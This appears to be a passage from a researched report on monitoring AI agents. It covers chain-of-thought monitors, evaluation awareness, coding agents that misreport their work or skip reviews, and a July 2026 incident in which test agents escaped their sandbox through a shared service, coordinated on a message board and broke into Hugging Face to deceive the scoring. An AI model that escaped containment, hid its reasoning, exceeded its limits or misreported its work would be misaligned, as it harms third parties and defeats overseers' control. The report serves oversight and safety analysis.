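The gain may have been smaller for Claude because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, whereas it had GPT-5's in full, or because the monitors were already catching Claude often from its actions. The monitors still missed about one hidden task in five when set to flag 5% of innocent runs. At that setting, a company whose agents completed 100,000 harmless runs a day would get 5,000 false alarms a day.

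OpenAI's researchers tested the value of the chain of thought on a wider range of tasks. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, used three kinds of test, each designed so that the researchers could know what the monitor ought to find:

- They changed something in the agent's instructions, measured whether its behaviour changed, and asked the monitor to identify the influence.
- They set problems with only a few possible methods of solution, and asked the monitor which method the agent had used.
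- They set tasks in which the result revealed the behaviour. If an agent passed the tests for a coding task that was impossible to do honestly, it must have cheated, and the monitor had to find evidence of this.

Guan and colleagues scored monitors by multiplying the share of real cases they caught by the share of other cases they correctly left alone. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest scores 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25. Unlike simple accuracy, this score does not depend on how often an agent misbehaves, so it can be used to compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does.

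Monitors given only the chain of thought did considerably better than those given only the agent's actions and final answers. Monitors given everything generally did best. Longer reasoning also made agents easier to monitor. Scores were generally low when monitors had only actions or very short reasoning, and Guan and colleagues doubt that developers could rely on monitoring to keep future systems safe under those conditions unless monitors improve greatly.

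They also found three ways a developer can make detection easier. The developer can replace a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which has similar ability but takes more computing power. It can let a weak monitor think for longer, which helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. Or it can ask the agent follow-up questions and show the monitor how the agent reasons about its answers. This last method worked in many of the tests, but the result is preliminary.

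All of these methods require a model that does much of its work in readable text, and some newer designs do less of it there. A looped language model passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before producing each piece of text, so it can do more work without writing it down. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two small looped models. As in OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw only the models' actions did much worse than those that could read the reasoning. On a legal task, doubling the loops from four to eight cut the action-only score for the smaller model from 93% to 32%, while the score for the larger model rose slightly. Scores based on the chain of thought were more stable, though they fell on some science and engineering tasks when the model was trying to conceal something.

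### Training can teach a model to hide its intent

A developer who finds evidence of cheating in a model's chain of thought may want to penalise such reasoning in the next round of training. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by continuing to cheat without writing about it. If the penalty depends only on the text, both earn the same reward.

Guan and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of concealment in simple test models. They made the reinforcement learning reward depend directly on the content of the chain of thought, and the models learned to obscure their reasoning. OpenAI's tests detected the change, so a developer who ran them regularly would have some warning. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without this pressure on the reasoning, did not make OpenAI's models much harder to monitor. But Guan and colleagues warn that the pressure can also arise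 by accident, for example when developers reward short answers and the model learns to leave out steps.

This makes learning in use harder. Suppose the billing agent from the earlier example deletes a failing test to make its work look finished, and the monitor detects this because the agent's reasoning mentions it. If the developer trains the next version until the monitor stops flagging problems, reports of deleted tests will decline, but the developer cannot tell whether the agent has stopped deleting tests or has only stopped mentioning it. Checking the files directly would show whether the agent still deletes tests, but it would not reveal failures that can be detected only from the reasoning. It is therefore safer to use a monitor's findings to decide what to investigate than to use its verdicts as a training reward.

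Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), additional training raised the share of cases that a monitor detected on a coding test from 1.4% to 37.4%, which still left more than 60% undetected. Most of the gain remained when the researchers removed passages that the model had copied. The improvement was small on tests of science and general knowledge, where scores were already high.

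## What monitoring of AI systems in use has found

In the experiments above, researchers planted the dangerous actions, so they knew how many a monitor should have found. A company monitoring its agents during real work doesn't know how many dangerous actions they took, so it can only estimate how many its monitor missed.

### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models, as the monitor that reviews its employees' coding agents after each session. This is a form of internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before release. The monitor reads everything an agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, and grades any suspicious behaviour by severity. The top grade is for rare and serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming. Human reviewers from OpenAI's safety oversight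 and security incident teams receive the more serious cases within 30 minutes, which may be soon enough to withdraw an agent's credentials before its next job.

The monitor covers 99.9% of this coding traffic. The rest comes mostly from unusual or local set-ups that OpenAI had not yet connected. IT Brief UK reports that the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking misbehaviour, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

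If the total was 20 million, about one trajectory in 20,000 raised a moderate alert, and up to 20,000 others went unread. Since there were no top-grade alerts, the rule of three would put the rate of behaviour serious enough to warrant one below 1.5 in 10 million, but only for behaviour that the monitor can recognise. The 99.9% figure also excludes agents doing other kinds of work. For example, after agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the attack.

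The monitor found agents that tried to get around restrictions, upload files to the public internet or manipulate users with planted instructions. In one case, after hundreds of requests for the time, a model began to answer with orders to delete security files. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, though some outside readers thought the model was trying to make the requests stop. OpenAI reported no sabotage or scheming. Mostly it saw agents too eager to finish users' tasks.

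### What agreement with employee reports validates

OpenAI also compared the monitor's alerts with what its employees had noticed. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through internal channels, as well as others that nobody reported. This is good evidence that it catches failures employees notice and report, but much weaker evidence that it catches subtle ones. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the result means little if employees catch only obvious cases.

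Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions, conspicuously in 100 and subtly in 900, and employees report 50 of the conspicuous cases. A monitor that catches every conspicuous case and a third of the subtle ones will flag all 50 reported cases and 350 others, but miss the remaining 600.

Synthetic attacks provide a harder test. A company writes transcripts containing harm that a badly aligned agent might do, runs its monitor on them and counts how many get flagged. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this. GovAI criticises Anthropic for publishing only the share flagged at the start, because later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of what reaches them, the company catches 54%. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of attacks that gets through each stage, how much of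 each kind of traffic they monitor, and how long detection takes. The test results would still depend on how closely the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

Another concern is that GPT-5.4 was often checking its own work. A member of OpenAI's monitoring team replied that the company reads each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. Older models from the same company probably share some of GPT-5.4's blind spots, so this helps less than the number of readings suggests.

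A monitor can also overlook misbehaviour that nobody thought to describe to it. In *Hodoscope* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rated a coding agent's problematic action as not suspicious. The paper presents a tool that works without a list of misbehaviours. It splits trajectories into single actions, summarises each one without the details of the task, and plots the summaries on a map where similar actions lie close together. A person then inspects points on the map and decides which actions are suspicious. The researchers added examples found this way to the instructions of weaker AI judges, which had not previously been told to look for such behaviour. This modestly improved the judges' ability to tell cheating from honest work, by up to 6.5 points on a 100-point scale.

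### What public coding sessions contain

Outsiders can't read OpenAI's internal logs, but some programmers publish their own. A 2026 study examined 8,600 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from the researchers' own work. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, looked for two kinds of misbehaviour by the coding agents. An agent weakened oversight if it reduced scrutiny of its own work without the user's informed permission, for instance by skipping a required review. It oversold its results if it would leave a reasonable user thinking the work was more complete or better tested than the transcript showed.

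The researchers called a case severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. Of the public sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of weakening oversight and 1.8% contained a severe case of overselling.

In one of the overselling cases, the agent was supposed to interview a user about planned software and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen answers came back empty. The agent made up an answer to each question, saved the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled, and presented them as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

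To guard against false accusations, the study used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which built the best case it could for the agent before deciding whether to uphold a severe verdict. Missing evidence of severity also counted in the agent's favour. But an agent that skipped a required check was at fault even if it admitted this to the user or ran the check later.

Nearly half of the severe cases of weakened oversight came from a single user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Without those cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1%. Many of the other sessions required no review, so the agent had nothing to evade. The rate therefore depends partly on how many programmers write down rules for their agents.

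In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted a failure whenever a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Their 20,574 sessions included SWE-chat and a larger set of session histories that programmers had left in public code repositories. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible failures and kept 16,118 after a second check, or about 78 per 100 sessions. Two experts judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

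In 38% of these failures the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 23% it misreported its own work. About 90% wasted the developer's time or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. That last figure is less certain because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample. The overall failure rate fell over the period of the study, but broken instructions and misreporting became a larger share of the remaining failures.

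Tang and colleagues' method relies on developers' objections, so it misses failures that developers don't notice, such as when an agent falsely reports that its tests passed and the developer believes it. It also misses failures that developers fix by hand without comment.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The table uses the assumed total of 20 million trajectories for OpenAI.

| | OpenAI's monitor | Study of 8,600 sessions | Tang and colleagues |
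|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Behaviour graded moderate or worse | Severe weakening of oversight; severe overselling | Any failure the developer objected to |
| Whose sessions | OpenAI employees | Programmers who share their logs | Programmers who share their logs |
| Judge | GPT-5.4 Thinking, then people | Claude Opus 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4, twice |
| Result | About 1 in 20,000 trajectories | 1.9% and 1.8% of public sessions | 78 failures per 100 sessions |

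The 1.9% is about 380 times OpenAI's rate, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents behave 380 times better.

Definitions can explain much of the difference. Tang and colleagues found about 18 cases of misreporting per 100 sessions, while the study of 8,600 sessions found severe overselling in 1.8% of them, even though the two samples overlap. Much of that tenfold gap probably arises because the second figure covers only severe cases. OpenAI's scale runs up to coherent scheming, so an agent that skips a code review to save time may rank low on it. The figure of 1,000 excludes anything below moderate.

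The samples also differ. OpenAI's employees were using the company's agents on its own code. In SWE-chat, Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses that Tang and colleagues could attribute to a model, and the projects belonged to a wide range of people. Agents also have more chances to misbehave in long sessions, so the rate per session depends on what people use the agent for.

Workload also gives a company whose alerts interrupt people a reason to set a higher threshold than researchers who only want to count cases. Twenty million trajectories in five months is about 133,000 a day. If OpenAI's monitor had flagged 1.9% of them, reviewers would have received about 2,500 cases a day to look at promptly, instead of the roughly seven they did receive.

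Someone would have to run both judges on the same sessions to find out how much each of these matters. Until then, the comparison is not useful for ranking companies or models. A rate is more useful for tracking changes over time, provided the definition, the judge and the mix of work stay the same.

### An outside assessment of four developers

OpenAI decided what to publish about its own monitor, but outsiders had more say in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

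METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

Much of the evidence about motive comes from individual incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen happened in METR's own capability tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Participating companies supplied two anonymously, and the other 24 came from public documents. Of those 24, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which may only show that Anthropic publishes more of this material than others do.

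In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both went beyond its limits and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. However, an incident in which the agent did erase the evidence would be unlikely to get onto the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

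Cheating was common on long tasks. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter's account of the report, puts the rate at 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks. If a company had accepted every result that passed the automatic checks on those tasks, about one in six would have been dishonest. This percentage can't be applied to an agent's everyday work, because it comes from difficult test tasks and leaves out failed runs.

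METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

According to METR, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. These findings fit OpenAI's account of over-eager agents, though OpenAI was also one of METR's sources.

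METR found that monitoring systems in real use caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, although METR thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, because the monitors could read their planning.

The terms of this scrutiny were generous to the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Participants could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR states that nothing important to those conclusions was missing, except where noted in the report. It also left out some unflattering claims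 that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with these companies.

The companies could not veto the published report, and METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements. Still, these terms all favour the companies. That makes the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible more credible, since it was published despite them. More caution is needed about the finding that agents couldn't make those deployments robust, because a company with evidence that they could had ways to keep it out of the report.

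### Tests that models recognise

Monitoring finds an agent's failure only after it has happened in real work. Developers would rather find it in a test before release, but this is difficult if the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test can give a misleading estimate of how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of the tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of the real rate. If it recognises only 5% of them, the measured rate will be about 0.96%, which is close to the real one. Tests can also overestimate misbehaviour, because a model may behave worse if it concludes that its actions in a test have no consequences.

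Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort trajectories into tests and real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of trajectories from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The signs of a test were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file with a typical test name.

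Without being asked about testing, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how its work would be overseen in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of samples from real use.

OpenAI's simulated deployments, which replay real conversations and have the model write a new final reply, did much better. On every measure, rates of evaluation awareness in these replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, so in the sorting task GPT-5.2 judged at most 14% of the replays to be tests. In this comparison, though, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and it might notice the difference.

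Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave twelve models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and asked whether each came from a test. Given a random transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Among each company's models, the newest was the best at telling the two kinds apart.

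Li and colleagues also found that the result depends on which model wrote the real transcripts. All the models they compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Replacing up to the last nine messages with another model's did not remove this effect. But models gave similar average scores to transcripts from their own family and from others, 0.498 and 0.521 on a scale where 1 means certainly a test. This suggests that the change of author in OpenAI's replays matters little in itself.

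Recognition rates also depend on how the questions are worded. Questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another, so a low rate may only mean that the researchers used the wrong questions for that model. Li and colleagues therefore choose the best questions for each model separately.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not suspect one unprompted, or act on the suspicion if it does. Developers often look for signs of suspicion in what a model writes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), where Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting one. This comparison can reveal a problem but can't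 rule one out, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Replaying the work of agents

Conversations are fairly easy to replay because the model only has to write text. An agent also needs files to open and services that respond. OpenAI can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because the model might do the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI also often can't reconstruct the exact state of those systems at the time.

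Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools in about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' coding sessions. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge then compared the real and simulated endings of a session and had to say which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

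The imitator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had adjusted the imitator's instructions over several rounds so that it would do better against this judge. A judge based on a different model might detect flaws that this one does not.

Even a perfect replay of past usage contains only situations that have already occurred. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that many of the risks it tests for arise in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform. A model that roughly knows what work it usually gets could reasonably suspect a test whenever such a task appears, however realistic the details. Tests built from real usage are therefore least useful for anticipating the first serious failure in a new kind of job.

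### What analysis of customer traffic leaves out

Replays require real conversations, most of which belong to customers. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Software first removed account details and other identifying information. AI graders then checked the last reply in each conversation for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers published only overall rates and comparisons.

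To protect privacy, OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, which a person hiding a harmful project might well prefer. The study's main analysis excluded business accounts, coding agents and everything that customers' own software sends directly to OpenAI's models, so it covered little work in which agents had access to a company's systems. It also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons.

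These gaps could change the overall results. If the analysed conversations make up 40% of all use and go wrong 10 times in 100,000, while the rest go wrong 100 times in 100,000, the true overall rate is 64 in 100,000, more than six times the rate the analysis shows. Removing account details also hides the links between conversations, so someone who splits a harmful project across twenty harmless-looking conversations will appear in such data as twenty unconnected people.

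Outside researchers have even less data to work with. Williams and colleagues tried to estimate misbehaviour using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, by having three OpenAI models each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of them. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for a rough audit of chat models, but the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and the method may not work as well for agents.

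The largest gap is in models with published weights, because the developer receives no record of what happens when other people run them. Researchers can still test such a model on WildChat conversations, and a company that runs one can monitor its own agents. But a user can also remove the model's safety training and run it without a monitor. The figures above will not include what that model does unless a victim or an investigator reports it.

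## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to do this. OpenAI had put several layers of safeguards around the agents and had been seeing milder forms of the same behaviour since May. The case therefore tests both the strategy's claim that layers stop a single failure from causing harm and its claim that operation reveals failures in time to correct them.

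The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint inquiry with the AI safety group Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

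The main intrusion began on 11 July. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

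### Which safeguards were in place

| Layer | State during the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Present, but the main model was a research prototype | Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway |
| Filters against hacking | Switched off for the test | None |
| Production instructions and AI reviewer of risky actions | Not applied | None |
| Sandbox and network limits | Present | Agents got past them through flaws in a shared service |
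| Chain-of-thought monitor | In use elsewhere, never extended to these evaluations | None |
| Security monitoring | Present | Raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| Human responders | Present | Let one run continue, repaired one route and resumed testing |

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters. The filters are meant to stop a model from doing dangerous hacking, so they would interfere with a test of how well it can hack. OpenAI says the filters would have flagged the attack, but they would probably have flagged honest attempts at the tasks too.

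That reason does not apply to a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts people, because the agent can still attempt the task. OpenAI's explanation for the lack of such a monitor changed. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally left its newest deployment safeguards off because the evaluation was testing cyber vulnerabilities. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described a failure of coverage. Chain-of-thought monitors already covered many of the company's training runs and most of its internal coding, but they did not run on these evaluations. A test designed to bring out dangerous abilities therefore ran without the safeguard most likely to reveal an agent's intentions.

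The production instructions, which tell an agent to stay within its task, might also have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that these instructions, together with the software that normally surrounds the model, could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. Even so, a hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others. OpenAI also tried its AI reviewer on some of the trajectories from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

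The layers that were present shared a weakness, because the network limits and the separation between agents both depended on one internal service. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use this service to fetch it. The service was partly a precaution, since it spared the sandboxes direct contact with the internet. But it could reach the internet, and all the agents used it. Previously unknown flaws in the service gave the agents a way out, and sharing it gave them a way to communicate. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, and the agent then got around them through the service. The precaution provided the escape route, which is the kind of interaction Charles Perrow warned about.

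Safety training had some effect on individual agents. Some refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, which it regarded as manipulation. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon took part. METR searched all its trajectories for agents that thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

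Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack with its own safeguards. Its security system, which uses AI to sort real warnings from routine noise, connected several signals and revealed the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Activity had already fallen by then because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR does not know why they stopped but suspects that some outside process ended their runs, so the containment may have been partly due to luck.

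When Hugging Face staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety filters raised false alarms and blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The agents that carried out the attack had been operating without such filters. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers.

### Impossible tasks, persistence and communication

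OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of tasks with no solution, a model that kept trying, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal.

No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, but METR reports that the benchmark's creators think roughly 30–40% of the tasks cannot be completed using the specified flaw, which would leave an agent no honest way to make progress on them.

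OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working where a less persistent model might have given up, and it let some agents do far more reasoning than customers can buy. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to examine their surroundings and find the message board. OpenAI had also accidentally rewarded related behaviour during training, when some agents that lacked a working tool got around the restrictions on their environment, finished the task and received credit for it. Agents probed their restrictions more often as one of the training runs that produced the model progressed.

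Communication then let every agent use what any one of them had discovered. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. There is about a 70% chance that at least one will succeed. The expected number of escapes is 1.2 if the agents are isolated, but if the first to escape tells the others how, all 1,200 can get out.

The agents also used the board to do work that no single agent could have done. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were short of time to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances of passing, and these volunteers often reasoned that the information would help the group. OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and the first treated this as permission.

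The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to generate the correct flags without solving the tasks. But their instructions said they would fail if they did not solve the tasks, and after reading the benchmark's published description they expected the scoring program to check for this. According to METR, most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version did not check, so they could have submitted the flags without the attack.

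OpenAI initially said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR had AI analysts classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts judged that about 60% wanted mainly to understand the scoring and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' trajectories. METR did not check these classifications closely, but if they are right, hiding the answers more securely would not have removed the main motive.

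OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to accept its description of the combination of conditions as "rare and unexpected". On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried to break into the shared service to get them. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note on that service asking whether any other agent had it. Tasks without a solution, persistence and improvised communication were precursors of the attack, and all had appeared two months before it.

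### Six weeks of warnings

| Date | What OpenAI staff observed | What followed | Time relative to 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders handling the July compromise did not know of it | About six weeks before |
| 27 June | ExploitGym agents using the board and moving through the internal network | The run continued | 14 days before |
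| 5 July | An administrator-level compromise of the shared service | Staff rebuilt the service and evaluations resumed on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity linked to the service | Staff stopped the runs and uncovered the breach | 8 days after |

Members of an internal OpenAI team were the first to notice both the communication and the internet access, the two abilities that together later made the attack possible. This knowledge did not reach the people who would have to respond to a security failure.

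The responders on 27 June had even clearer evidence. An automated alert led them to unusual activity in the research network, and they traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board and moving between systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for this advice. One plausible explanation is that signs of hacking looked normal because the agents were taking a hacking test. But the test required them to attack an assigned program, and they were attacking the equipment around it.

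On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the shared service crashed it. Staff investigating the next day found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had identified and built a replacement. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect. The leaders in charge did not know the board existed or why it mattered, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

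They had treated the compromise as a software defect. That was correct but incomplete. The agents' first few attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, but they still had unsolvable tasks and plenty of time. Some ran on a model trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. Agents reached the internet through the new service less than two days after it came online.

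The signals stayed separate partly because different people received them and nobody was clearly responsible for combining evidence about a model's behaviour with evidence about security. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Each group could also find a local explanation for what it had seen. The nuclear industry had a similar problem before Three Mile Island, but it had to pass the warning between companies, while OpenAI only had to pass it between teams.

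Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

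So the second claim is only half right in this case. Mild failures came first and staff noticed them weeks in advance, which might seem the hardest conditions to meet, but the response failed. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says that they should have.

### Would the new monitor have stopped it?

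OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring system had been running, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents' reasoning contained plenty for a monitor to find. Agents often stated in it that the attack was unauthorised. Many discussed changing the record of their actions to deceive the scoring program, but METR saw no similar interest in disguising their chains of thought.

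The claim still does not rest on a fair test of the monitor. After the incident, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, then tested the improved version on the same incident. The result shows that the monitor can recognise a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but it could miss new kinds of attack much more often. OpenAI could get better evidence by running the monitor as it stood in early July, or by testing the current version on an incident that was not used to develop it.

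OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for the comparison. In a hacking test, most agents write attack code for legitimate reasons. If 20,000 agents were working honestly and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would receive 200 false alerts.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the trajectories and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code was malicious. A monitor based on a similar model might also be too lenient.

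Even if the claim is right, a day's warning is much less than OpenAI already had. People at the company noticed the message board about six weeks before the attack, and two weeks before the attack they traced misconduct to the evaluation that later caused the breach. Another alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the agents.

### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the discovery, OpenAI halted work in its research clusters that let its most capable models run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with the research model's family, but it later found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

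It addressed the common cause by removing the shared service from the research sandboxes and starting to place two separate sets of network controls around risky work. As a result, one compromised component should no longer be enough for an escape.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider monitoring, which now covers all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more capable AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That extra computing may help explain why the company had not monitored everything before.

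OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to prove conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The new rule reverses the burden of proof from June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

The events of 19 July suggest how much difference this could make. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, and they later gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Under the new rule, they would have paused the agents by 12:33. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets included credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring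 tool, so delay can also endanger the layer that raised the alarm.

Pausing an hour after detection would still be too late to prevent some harms. On 11 July, agents shared Hugging Face's internal credentials with one another 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page. The rule will also interrupt research whenever staff cannot resolve a false alarm in time, so it will be burdensome if false alarms are common.

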